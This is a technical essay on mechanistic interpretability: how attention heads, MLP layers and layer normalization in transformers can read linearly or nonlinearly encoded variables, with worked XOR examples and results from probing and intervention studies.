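If V contains every function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, a representation may contain information that no function in V can use. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does. For a reader who cannot decrypt it, its V-information about those plans is close to zero. Decrypting the message raises the V-information, just as the later layers of Alain and Bengio's networks made the image class easier to extract.

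Linear accessibility is a special case of V-information. If V consists of linear predictions with Gaussian noise of fixed size, the V-information equals the variance in A that linear regression explains. The choice of V can make a large difference. For example, if a and b are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the pair (a, b) has no V-information about whether a and b are equal when V contains only linear classifiers, but one bit when V contains functions that can use the product ab.

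### How much syntax a head could extract

Pimentel and colleagues applied the principle to syntax. A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, such as an adjective to its noun. Attention heads are the only components that combine several tokens, so they are the natural place to look for a use of such links. Their probe has a query matrix and a key matrix with 64 rows each, the same size as in the models' own heads. Both matrices start with random entries, and training adjusts only them, not the language model. The probe computes scores and softmax weights for all pairs of words. The probability it assigns to a tree is the product of the weights on the tree's links, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees.

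The division adds a step that heads don't perform, because no head computes whether its weights form a tree. The probe's results therefore reflect both a head's access to the links and some assembly done outside the head.

The experiments used BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which date from 2018 and 2019, are far smaller than current models, and were trained to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Pimentel and colleagues used a larger neural parser to estimate that an average 15-word English sentence holds 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. At the best layer of each model, the attentional probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, or 90%, 89% and 82% of the estimate. The results for BERT on Basque, Tamil and Turkish followed the same pattern.

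The same probe could not recover most of the tree from an untrained network with BERT's architecture, so training put syntax into a form that heads can use. When the experimenters forced the key matrix to equal the query matrix, the best result in English fell to 23 bits. This restricted version resembles the structural probe, a popular earlier tool that applies a single learned projection to all words. With equal matrices, the score for words i and j is the same as for j and i, and a word's score with itself is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. None of the heads O'Desky examined has this form. Earlier probes therefore underestimated what heads can extract, because they were more restricted than heads are.

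But BERT's heads did not compute such trees. When Pimentel and colleagues put the trained heads' weights into the formula for trees, no head produced trees close to the correct ones, and all scored far below the probe. Different heads may each capture part of a tree. *Derivational Probing* (2025) cites earlier analyses in which single heads tended to align with dependency relations. Still, the 28 bits are only an upper limit on what a head uses, and Pimentel and colleagues say they do not know how close the models come to it.

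The principle also stops being useful for large components. If V contained every function the whole of BERT can compute, nearly all the information would count as extractable from any layer. A low result would then more likely reflect a badly trained probe than information missing from the representation.

### Later probes of the same kind

Few later probes have the form of a head. The "attention probes" in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) learn one or more query vectors, which are the same for every text, and use them to weight each token when classifying a whole text. They score each token separately, so they cannot compare two tokens as a head does. The syntax probes in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) go back to a single learned projection. *Relation Geometry in Semantic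 Space of Language Models* (2026) is closer to the principle because it uses a bilinear probe for relations between words, such as synonymy.

The most direct successor concerns images. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps one vector per patch, as a language model does per token. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe modelled on self-attention to judge whether two patches belong to the same object. In the large version of Meta's DINOv2, the probe was right for 90.2% of pairs, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". From the middle layers on, it did clearly better than a linear probe.

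Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents the relation quadratically, but the comparison with the linear probe is not enough to show that. Their linear probe adds a score for one patch to a score for the other, and no such sum can express whether two things match, even if each patch stores its object's identity linearly. In a test image with four identical cars, Li and colleagues subtracted the activations of one car's patches from those of the matching patches in the other three. The differences formed three linearly separable clusters, one for each of those three cars. The encoding inside each patch may well be linear, even though the relation requires a product.

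There is some evidence that the model uses this information. In two middle layers, the probe's scores correlated weakly with the attention weights (0.16 and 0.20). Shuffling the corresponding part of the activations between patches lowered a standard score for separating individual objects, from 35.1% to 28.2%. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the probe is less reliable when two patches of the same object are far apart, a decline that the overall accuracy does not show. In the successor model DINOv3, the average probability it gave that two such patches belong together was 74% when they were less than three steps apart and 52% to 58% when they were 15 to 22 steps apart. Two other types of probe showed the same decline. Because two random patches of one object usually lie close together, a probe can score well overall without recognizing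 the object as a whole.

### What trained heads do read

To show that a model uses a variable, and not just that it could, one has to intervene. The obvious method is to delete the direction a probe found and see whether the model gets worse. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that this often fails to remove the information, since a new probe trained after the deletion recovers the variable from other directions.

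In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) work instead inside the 64 or 128 dimensions in which a head compares queries and keys. For a feature such as "this item is a fruit", they collect keys that match the query on that feature and keys that do not. They average the matrix q kᵀ over each group and subtract one average from the other. The singular vectors of the difference span the feature's subspace. Because the score is bilinear, any feature that changes the average score must appear in the difference, so a linear method cannot miss it at this stage.

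Lee and colleagues examined heads in Llama 3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories occupied a single dimension. They then swapped the five-dimensional subspace spanned by these dimensions between the keys of two items, using the same formula as a linear interchange intervention. Much of the attention moved from one item to the other, for instance from a fruit to an animal. Swapping a random subspace of the same size had much less effect.

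Other heads helped answer questions such as which box contains the jam. They relied partly on the order of the object-box pairs, which took up two or three dimensions, and partly on the object's identity, which took up nine or ten. Exchanging either subspace moved some of the attention, and exchanging both moved most of it. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) likewise traces attention to low-dimensional features that earlier components write into tokens and heads then read.

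These are the best cases for linear alignment maps so far, because the subspaces are small and swapping them changes what the head does. However, part of the scores remained unexplained in Llama, and the method finds only features that the experimenter has thought of in advance. Lee and colleagues also trained small heads on an artificial task with two known variables. When the variables together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in overlapping directions (superposition), and the method no longer recovered the right number of dimensions for each.

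## What MLP layers can read

An MLP layer can read the whole residual stream, unlike a single attention head. Its input matrix usually preserves all the information in the stream, and its neurons together can compute functions that no single neuron could.

### The input matrix loses nothing

In GPT-2 small, W_in turns the 768 entries of a token's normalized stream into 3,072 numbers, one per neuron. The matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a certain set of perpendicular directions. This step loses information only if a singular value is zero, because the matrix then maps that direction to zero. If all 768 singular values are above zero, the matrix has full rank, and W⁺ from the earlier argument recovers the input exactly.

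Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, plotted the 100 smallest singular values of W_in for each of the model's 12 layers. The vast majority were well away from zero, and they concluded that the matrices have full rank, so multiplying by W_in loses no information. They also looked for directions of the stream after layer 8 that the query matrices of all later heads send to zero, and found none, so in this model even the heads of the last three layers together read every direction of the stream.

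The next step could still lose information, because GPT-2's neurons use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that turns strongly negative inputs into almost zero. To measure how much survives, Makelov and colleagues took 2,000 activations of an MLP layer after this step and trained a linear regression to recover the stream's projection onto a random direction. The regressions explained 71% of the variance on average over many directions and all layers. Each regression had fewer samples than the layer has neurons, so more data might have improved the fit. In a second test, they added a small vector to the stream or subtracted it, and trained a linear classifier on the neurons' activations to tell which they had done. The classifier was right 99.6% of the time when the vector was a tenth as long as the stream's own vector, and 83% of the time when it was a thousandth as long.

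An MLP layer's bottleneck is its output. W_out maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so it sends at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space to zero. The layer can therefore compute many more functions of its input than it can write to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues show that the dimensions sent to zero can also make interventions inside MLP layers misleading.

### One neuron and a layer of neurons

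The readout argument does hold for a single neuron, whose nonlinearity adds little to what a linear probe could do with the one projection the neuron receives. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proved a version of this for layers that store many features in superposition. Giving each probe a bias and an activation function, which makes it a neuron, does not significantly raise the number of features the layer can store in a form the probes can recover.

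The standard example of a function that a neuron cannot compute is exclusive or (XOR). Let a and b be two bits stored on perpendicular axes of the stream, so that the activation is the point (a, b). Let V = a XOR b, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 otherwise. Grosse and Ba mention in *CSC421/2516 Lecture 3* that a short convexity proof shows no straight line separates the two cases. The point (½, ½) lies halfway between (0, 1) and (1, 0), where V is 1, so if both of those points are on one side of a line, (½, ½) is on that side too. But (½, ½) also lies halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where V is 0, so it would have to be on the other side as well. A threshold on one projection can get three of the four cases right. If the four cases are equally likely, the best linear regression predicts ½ every time.

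Two neurons solve the problem:

V = ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both neurons receive the same projection, a + b, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2. The second neuron is active only when a + b is above 1, and its weight of −2 makes the combined output for 2 the same as for 0. W_out can write this output along an unused direction of the stream. V is then linearly accessible, so any later head or neuron can read it in its first multiplication.

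The first neuron is linear here because a + b is never negative. The residual stream carries a and b past the MLP layer unchanged, so the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) is enough to make V linearly accessible. Its output is 1 only when both bits are 1, and a later component can compute V by adding a and b and subtracting twice that output. Both neurons are needed only if V is to have its own direction.

Nor does the neuron need such carefully chosen weights. Suppose it computes g(ua + wb + c), with any weights u and w and any bias c. On the four inputs this equals a constant, plus a multiple of a, plus a multiple of b, plus δab, where

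δ = g(u + w + c) − g(u + c) − g(w + c) + g(c)

If g were linear, δ would be zero, but for a curved function like GELU it is almost never exactly zero, even with random weights. When δ is nonzero, a later linear read can cancel the other terms, divide by δ to get ab, and compute V as a + b − 2ab. If δ is small, the read needs large weights, which also magnify noise.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) shows that some variables take larger weights to read than others, using a toy network whose task is to compute the logical AND of pairs of inputs. The paper sorts the network's neurons into four classes and gives weights for reading different variables from the total output of each class. Reading a single input takes weights of up to 4, and reading the XOR of two inputs takes weights of up to 13.3. Both are linearly accessible, but a probe trained with a penalty on large weights will tend to find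 the input and not the XOR. The paper offers this as a reason probes often generalize reasonably well, even though directions for XORs are common in trained models.

Many newer language models, including the Llama family, use a gated MLP, in which each neuron passes one linear read through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second linear read. For these models, even the claim about single neurons needs changing. If the stream also supplies a constant, one gated neuron can compute ReLU(a + b)·(2 − a − b), which is 0 when the bits a and b agree and 1 when they differ.

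### A trained network with an MLP at the end

These constructions show what an MLP could read. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) tested whether training produces encodings that only an MLP can read. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of its linear unembedding. They also trained a linear probe on the same hidden states, without letting the probe influence the transformer. On new problems, the MLP was right about 95% of the time and the probe about 20%, compared with about 1% for guessing. With other random starting weights, some networks arranged the numbers in a circle, a solution that earlier researchers had found for modular arithmetic, and the linear probe succeeded on those networks too.

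The linear probe could not have scored low with an ordinary unembedding, because the unembedding would itself be a successful linear probe. Saurez and colleagues conclude that a network must encode a feature linearly if the component reading it is linear, but that linear encoding is optional if the component is nonlinear.

The paper nevertheless presents its work as an architectural explanation of why linear methods succeed throughout a transformer. Its main theorem is that any feature a transformer communicates through a linear interface lies in a fixed subspace. The interfaces it names are the unembedding and the value and output matrices of attention heads, but not the MLP input matrix W_in. Its definition of a communicable feature already requires that a linear function can recover the feature. An MLP layer reads the residual stream at every depth, so the paper's experiment gives reason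 to expect that nonlinear encodings are possible at every depth before the last.

### Swapping V before the MLP

If the network can use V, an experimenter may want to intervene on it. Suppose an algorithm's causal variables are a and V, for instance because the network has to output both the first bit and whether the two bits differ. An interchange intervention on V has to combine the source input's V with the base input's a. Before the MLP layer, the activation that stores this combination is (a, a XOR V), since b always equals a XOR V.

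Take (0, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. The source has V = 1 and the base has a = 0, so the activation should become (0, 1). A linear swap adds P(h_source − h_base) to the base, which means that

P(1, 0) = (0, 1)

Now exchange the two inputs. The source has V = 0 and the base has a = 1, so (1, 0) should become (1, 1), which requires

P(−1, 0) = (0, 1)

However, any matrix P satisfies P(−1, 0) = −P(1, 0), so P(−1, 0) would have to be (0, −1). Therefore no linear swap meets both conditions. The intervention has to raise b from 0 to 1 in both cases, even though the difference between source and base changes sign between them.

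The nonlinear alignment map φ(a, b) = (a, a XOR b) avoids this difficulty. It gives V its own coordinate, which the experimenter swaps before applying φ again to restore the original format. The map can be extended to an invertible function on the whole plane by leaving b unchanged where a < ½ and replacing it with 1 − b everywhere else. This is much simpler than the lookup table that Sutter and colleagues needed for their theorem.

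The proof against linear swaps assumes that the result must be one of the four activations that ordinary runs produce. Interchange intervention accuracy doesn't require this, because it depends only on the network's output. A linear swap can therefore keep a and replace the sum a + b with the source's. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, the result is (1, −1), which no input produces. The two neurons in the table receive only the sum, which is now 0, and they correctly output V = 0. The swap works for all sixteen pairs of inputs because both V and the neurons' outputs depend only on a + b.

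The readout argument is therefore partly right even here. If all the neurons that use a variable read the same projection, swapping that projection changes the variable. But whether swapping a given projection works depends on the particular neurons. An MLP that computes V as |a − b|, from the neurons ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), returns 2 for the activation (a, b) = (1, −1). For that MLP, the experimenter would have to swap a − b instead.

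If a layer contains both pairs of neurons and averages their results, no linear swap works. A linear swap that changes V and keeps a must set the second entry to b_source + p(a_source − a_base) for some constant p. If a = 0 in the base, the sources (1, 0) and (1, 1) produce (0, p) and (0, p + 1), where the layer should return 1 and 0 respectively. When a = 0, the layer returns 0 only at (0, 0), so p + 1 = 0 and p = −1. But the layer returns ½ at (0, −1) instead of 1.

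Standard DAS would also fail to find the swap that does work for the first MLP, because that swap reads along one direction and writes along another, while DAS uses orthogonal projections. The only orthogonal swap that keeps a and changes anything replaces b with the source's b. This gives the right V only when base and source have the same a, as they do in half of all pairs.

### Represented or computed

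Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes the general objection that a function that starts with a linear transformation is "no more linear for it". Hewitt adds that an MLP has enough neurons to approximate rather complex functions. The XOR example supports this.

A defender of linear maps can reply that the model has not yet computed V before the MLP layer, as with the image classes in Alain and Bengio's early layers. The stream represents a and b along separate directions, and the MLP computes V from them and writes it along a new direction. On this view, an MLP never reads a nonlinear encoding, and an experimenter using linear maps will find V one layer later.

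Some distinction like this is necessary, because if a layer represented everything that later layers can compute from it, the embedding of a prompt would already represent the model's answer. The swap with φ does not make this distinction. It succeeds before any component has combined a and b, because φ computes the XOR itself.

But the reply can also make the claim about linear encoding true by definition. If every nonlinear step counts as computing a new variable, no experiment could reveal a nonlinear representation. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that no causal variable in a pretrained language model was known to have a nonlinear representation. Their observation is informative only if some result could have counted as a nonlinear representation.

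The activations alone do not tell us which variables to treat as the basic ones. Among a, b and V, each is the XOR of the other two. If e1 and e2 are the axes that hold a and b, the stream contains

a·e1 + b·e2 = a(e1 + e2) + V·e2 − 2aV·e2

The right-hand side is also a sum of fixed vectors, each scaled by one of the features a, V and aV, where the product aV is 1 when both a and V are true. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues allowed for this kind of redescription in "more exotic features". The description with a and b is shorter, and it is the only one of the two in which a linear function recovers every feature. These are good reasons to prefer it, but they do not show that V is absent.

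Two hypothetical networks illustrate the difficulty. In the first, a and b are bits of the input, and an MLP layer calculates a XOR b. In the second, an early layer works out a bit V from the text, such as whether a statement is true. A later layer stores b = a XOR V next to an unrelated bit a and erases V, which is how a one-time pad encrypts a message with a as the key. Both networks then have the same four activations and the same MLP, whose output a XOR b equals V in the second network. Most people would say that the MLP computes V in the first network and decodes it in the second. No intervention at this layer or later can distinguish the networks, because they are identical from this layer on.

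Interventions at earlier layers can distinguish the two networks. In the second network, V has its own direction in an early layer, and changing it there changes b. In the first, V has no such direction in any earlier layer. So "represented" and "computed" can mark a real difference between networks, but the difference is in how the activation was produced, which a linear probe on the activation itself cannot establish.

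### Where a variable first appears

Researchers usually treat a variable as represented from the first layer at which a probe or an alignment map finds it. That layer depends on the tool. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) compares linear probes with small MLP probes on PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts time series such as electricity use. For three constructed variables, including the volatility of the series, the MLP probes were about as accurate at the embedding as they ever became, while the linear probes improved at the MLP layer. A researcher using only linear probes would therefore conclude that the MLP layer produces these variables, even though MLP probes can read them from the embedding.

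The paper defends the linear probes because PatchTST's forecasting head is linear, so they measure whether information is in a form the head can use. This reasoning is sound for activations that go straight to the head. But the embedding feeds into a full transformer layer, so by the architectural bottleneck principle, a more powerful probe would be better there.

Alignment maps have the same problem. On the hierarchical equality task, linear maps fit the tested algorithms better in the network's first layer than in later ones, which suggests that the equalities are present in the first layer and then fade. This difference disappeared when Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with more flexible maps. The linear result still shows that the format of the information changes from layer to layer, but the accuracies are not enough to tell which layer represents the variable.

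A linear probe can also find variables that the network does not use in the way they suggest. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. The digit at position D is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 255 in base 16, for example, the digit at position 1 is 15. The transformers solved 99.83% of problems with combinations of N and B that they had not seen in training. The formula suggests an algorithm in stages, and linear probes seemed to confirm it. At the token that gives D, they recovered B^D almost perfectly after the first layer, and the quotient N / B^D with an R² of 0.96 two layers later. A linear regression on N, B and D themselves reached only 0.25 and 0.50.

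Darade and Thorat then tested what this token passes on to the positions that produce the answer. For these positions only, they replaced the token's keys and values with those from a run that differed in just one of the three inputs. Changing N or B never changed the answer, although it should have if the token passed on the quotient. Changing D produced the other run's answer in 99.84% of cases. The token therefore passed on only D, even though it contained a linearly accessible quotient. A wider search suggested that N, B and D reach the output positions mostly by separate routes and combine there.

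The probes succeeded partly because of the architecture, since they could recover much of the same information from untrained networks. Random neurons similarly make an XOR linearly accessible. These quantities meet the linear standard for being represented, but it would be wrong to include them as steps in an algorithm on that basis. Distinguishing represented variables from computed ones therefore requires interventions to show which variables later components use.

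A variable can also play a part in an algorithm without ever becoming linearly accessible. Add a third bit c, and let one MLP layer compute

ReLU(a + b + 2c − 2) − 2·ReLU(a + b + 2c − 3)

Both terms are 0 when c is 0, and the expression is the earlier formula for V when c is 1, so the layer computes "V and c" in one step. An algorithm that first computes V and then combines it with c gives the same results, but V is not linearly accessible in the stream before or after this layer. The defender's claim that V will be linearly accessible one layer later is therefore false in this case.

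A linear swap of both a and b before the layer would still change the output as this algorithm predicts, because it would replace the two inputs, as happened with the entailment subspace. We therefore can't tell from the swap whether V is a step in the network's computation or only in our description of it.

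## What layer normalization changes

Attention heads and MLP layers apply their matrices to a normalized copy of the residual stream, so their first step is not quite linear in the stream. Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* gives normalization and the MLP as the two main reasons later layers respond nonlinearly to an added vector.

### A linear map and a division

GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, with its mean subtraction, standard deviation s, gain γ and shift β. Llama and Qwen use RMSNorm, which leaves out the mean and the shift:

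RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h/r, with r = √((1/d) Σ h_i² + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm has the same constant inside s.

Most of LayerNorm is linear. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying h by the matrix C = I − 11ᵀ/d, where 1 is a vector of ones, and the gain γ acts as a diagonal matrix. A reading component with matrix W therefore computes

W LayerNorm(h) = W diag(γ) C h / s + Wβ

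and we can treat W diag(γ) C as one reading matrix. Interpretability researchers often fold these steps into the neighbouring weights before they study a model, but they cannot do the same with the division, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. Centring only makes the component blind to one direction, in which all entries of h are equal. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) shows that one can remove the mean from the stream beforehand, which turns a pre-norm transformer with LayerNorm into an equivalent one with RMSNorm. For our purposes it is therefore enough to look at RMSNorm without its gain.

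The remaining step is division by r, a single number that depends on every entry of h. If we ignore ε, r is the length of h divided by √d, so dividing by r gives every vector length √d. A pre-norm model normalizes only the copy of the vector that goes into a component. The stream keeps the original vector, and the component adds its output to that.

### How length disappears and returns

Linear accessibility in the stream can overestimate what a component can read, because multiplying the whole stream by a positive number does not change its normalized copy. Suppose h = (x, 0), where x is 1 or 3. A linear probe on the stream recovers x perfectly, but RMSNorm gives (1.414, 0) in both cases, so the next component cannot use x.

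The information is still in the stream, though. This component receives the same input for both values of x, so it writes the same output. If it writes a 1 into the second coordinate, the stream becomes (1, 1) or (3, 1). These vectors point in different directions, so the next component can tell them apart.

The same arrangement lets a component read something that no linear function of the stream contains. Let h = (x, 1), where x can now also be negative:

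| x | h | RMSNorm(h) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | (−3, 1) | (−1.342, 0.447) |
| −1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (1.342, 0.447) |

On these inputs every linear function of h has the form ax + b. Its values at −1 and 1 lie between its values at −3 and 3, so no threshold can separate the cases with |x| = 1 from those with |x| = 3. After normalization, a threshold of 0.7 on the second coordinate separates them. If z is that coordinate, the linear function 1 + 3.618(1 − z) gives |x| exactly. The second coordinate was constant before the division and equals 1/r afterwards, so the component now receives information about the vector's original length. Normalization could make encodings by magnitude, which researchers have found in small recurrent networks, readable in the same way.

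With normalization, a single MLP neuron computes g(w · h/r + b), which depends on the length of h as well as on one projection. If b is zero, the boundary between active and inactive is still a hyperplane, because dividing by a positive number does not change the sign. Otherwise, the boundary is a cone around w, and the neuron responds to the angle between w and h. Among vectors of equal length, a smaller angle to w means a smaller distance from a stored pattern. RMSNorm therefore lets a neuron behave somewhat like the radial basis functions that Kriegeskorte and Douglas mention, which it could not do without normalization.

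Layer normalization lets a linear read compute an exclusive or. If the residual stream is (a, b, 1), where a and b are bits, its dot product with (0.366, 0.366, 1), divided by the stream's length, is 1 when the bits agree and 0.966 when they differ. To recover a XOR b, the read has to magnify this difference of about 3%, which also magnifies any noise.

In *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved that a network of linear layers and LayerNorm, with only three neurons per layer, can assign any labels to any m inputs if the number of layers grows in proportion to m. They also trained networks to memorize random labels for the images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. The best linear classifier got 18.51% of the training images right, and a network with LayerNorm as its only nonlinearity got 55.85%. They then removed the ReLUs from a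 ResNet and trained it on the correct labels. It classified 62.85% of new images correctly with LayerNorm, compared with 39.3% with batch normalization, which is a fixed linear map at test time.

These networks have an advantage over a transformer because each has a linear layer directly before every normalization, so training can adjust what contributes to the length. A pre-norm transformer divides by the length of the entire stream, which contains everything that earlier layers have written. Suppose we add 766 entries with an average square of 1 to the example with (x, 1). When |x| goes from 1 to 3, r then grows by only 0.5%, whereas it more than doubled before. All entries also share the same r, so each normalization gives a component only one nonlinear function of the stream. A component can easily read a variable this way only if the variable accounts for a good part of the stream's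 length.

### Acting through the scale

Normalization is the exception to the rule that unread directions have no effect on the output. Suppose that h has length 10, and add a perpendicular vector v, also of length 10, with Wv = 0. The sum has length 14.1, so after normalization the component receives Wh scaled down by a further factor of 1.41. If the component is the unembedding, all differences between token scores shrink by this factor. Log-odds of 4 between two tokens, or 98% against 2%, become 2.83, or 94% against 6%. The distribution over tokens becomes flatter, but their ranking stays the same.

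The direction and sign of v do not matter here. However many unread directions a stream has, together they affect a component only through one number, which rescales everything the component reads.

Trained models use this route. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, examined "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer, which have large output weights but hardly change the relative scores of the tokens. In GPT-2 small, the singular values of the unembedding drop close to zero at around the 755th of 768, so the unembedding maps about a dozen directions almost to zero. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into these directions.

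Stolfo and colleagues tested how the neurons work by replacing each neuron's activation with its average and measuring how much the model's loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token) changed. They then repeated this while holding the scale of the final LayerNorm at its original value. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the six entropy neurons they selected, it removed much of the effect, in some cases leaving only a small fraction.

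One of these neurons is especially active when a text repeats itself, which makes GPT-2 very sure of the next token. When Stolfo and colleagues kept the neuron's activation from rising above its usual level, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, fell by up to 70%. The neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very high losses when the model is confidently wrong. Attention heads that detect repetition help activate the neuron. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters, including Pythia, Gemma and Llama 2. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that removing entropy neurons also changes whether a model answers from its context or from memory, and that removing random neurons has a smaller effect.

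A search limited to the directions that the unembedding reads strongly would miss this mechanism. A linear alignment map can still find it, because an entropy neuron writes along one fixed direction, even though the model reads that direction nonlinearly.

The nearly unread directions also affect predictions more directly. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) examines the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Xu replaced the part of the final activation along these directions with its average, keeping the scale fixed so that the change could not act through the activation's length. This moved the token scores less than random changes of the same size did, but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. The two most likely tokens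 often differ along these directions, even though the vocabulary as a whole varies little along them. A direction with a small singular value can therefore still matter for prediction. Xu's set is larger than the dozen directions in GPT-2, so the result does not show that entropy neurons themselves have a large direct effect.

Layer normalization also affects interchange interventions. Swapping one variable usually changes the length of the stream vector, which rescales all the other variables as the next component reads them. This effect is small if the swapped part makes up little of the vector. Consistent with this, *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) gives a bound showing that a small change to h changes RMSNorm(h) by at most the size of that change times the largest gain, divided by r, so a change of a given size has less effect when the stream vector is longer.

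### Language models without normalization

If models relied heavily on the nonlinearity of normalization to decode variables, they should get much worse without it. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) replaced the scale s in GPT-2 small with its average over some sample texts, a constant, which makes LayerNorm an affine map. Replacing every scale at once broke the model, and fine-tuning could not repair it. But when Heimersheim replaced one at a time and fine-tuned the model on about 500 million tokens in total, the final loss was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that was fine-tuned the same way but kept its LayerNorm. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, was 29.5% instead of 30.0%. Heimersheim estimates that the drop in quality is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

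This works partly because the scale varies little from token to token. It is much larger only at the first token of a text and at the marker between texts, and Heimersheim gave these a separate constant until late in the process.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss was 0.014 to 0.067 higher than in models with ordinary fine-tuning, and longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. Most of what GPT-2 does can therefore be done with a fixed scale. This is good evidence that normalization does not invalidate the readout argument in these models, at least for the variables that matter most to their loss.

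The original models may still use the scale. In the medium-sized model, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53 after the removal of layer normalization, and the model became overconfident. Replacing the activations of its three strongest entropy neurons with their averages had raised the loss in the original model but had no effect after the removal. On a data set it had not been fine-tuned on, the largest model also had losses so high on a very small number of sequences that the average rose above 130.

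Researchers often estimate how much an attention head contributes to a token's score by treating the final normalization scale as fixed. Baroni and colleagues tested this estimate on the original GPT-2 small by subtracting the head's output, recomputing the scale, and measuring the change in the score. On average, the estimate differed from the measured change by 49% of the size of the effect. So although GPT-2 can learn to do without a variable scale, an analysis that treats the original model's scale as fixed can be quite wrong about single components.

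Later work confirms that normalizations can be removed from small models. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) faded out the normalizations inside the layers while training models of 1 to 30 million parameters on simple stories, and kept only the one before the unembedding. The loss was 0.7% to 1.5% higher than usual. The paper explains why the final normalization is harder to remove. Without it, once the correct token has the highest score, the model can lower its loss just by making the last activation longer, so lengths tend to grow during training. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) removed all 25 normalizations from a model of GPT-2's size with modified attention and MLP layers, and the loss rose by only 0.0087.

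Results from larger and more recent models are less favourable. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, observed that in models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, a few entries of the residual stream are very large for almost every token. In one model they trained, RMSNorm multiplied such an entry by a gain of 0.004, while most other gains were close to 1. The entry therefore adds a lot to r but almost nothing to what components read. Entropy neurons work the same way on a smaller scale.

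Qiu and colleagues then trained 2-billion-parameter models with RMSNorm replaced by a function that acts on each entry separately. The large entries mostly disappeared, but the loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216, and training was stable only at a low learning rate. This is a harder test than Heimersheim's, because these models had to learn everything without normalization, whereas GPT-2 only had to adjust to its removal at the end. It may be better evidence about training than about what a finished model computes. When Qiu and colleagues added learned gates that could rescale the activations directly, both in attention and after the replacement function, the loss fell to 1.969. The models apparently needed a way to rescale their activations depending on the input, and dividing by the length is only one such way.

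## Decoding over several layers and its cost

An activation in the middle of a transformer is input to every later layer, either directly or through what the layers in between have added to the residual stream. The information the network can use from that activation therefore depends on all the remaining layers together.

### The remaining network as reader

For any layer, there is a class of functions that the later layers could compute from its activations, given suitable weights. Adding another layer never makes this class smaller, because a layer whose W_O and W_out are zero writes nothing to the residual stream and leaves the rest of the computation unchanged. V-information relative to this class would measure how much about a variable the remaining layers could extract. A trained network has fixed weights and computes only one function from the class, but the class limits which encodings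 training could have produced.

The class can grow quickly with depth. Take the function

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, and falls back to 0 as x goes on to 1. Applying T to its own output gives a zigzag with four straight pieces, and every further application doubles the number of pieces. Suppose an early layer stores x, and the variable's value is the result of applying T twelve times. Twelve ReLU layers can decode it with two neurons each. A single ReLU layer would need at least 4,095 neurons, because the zigzag has 4,096 pieces and each neuron that reads x adds only one bend. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072.

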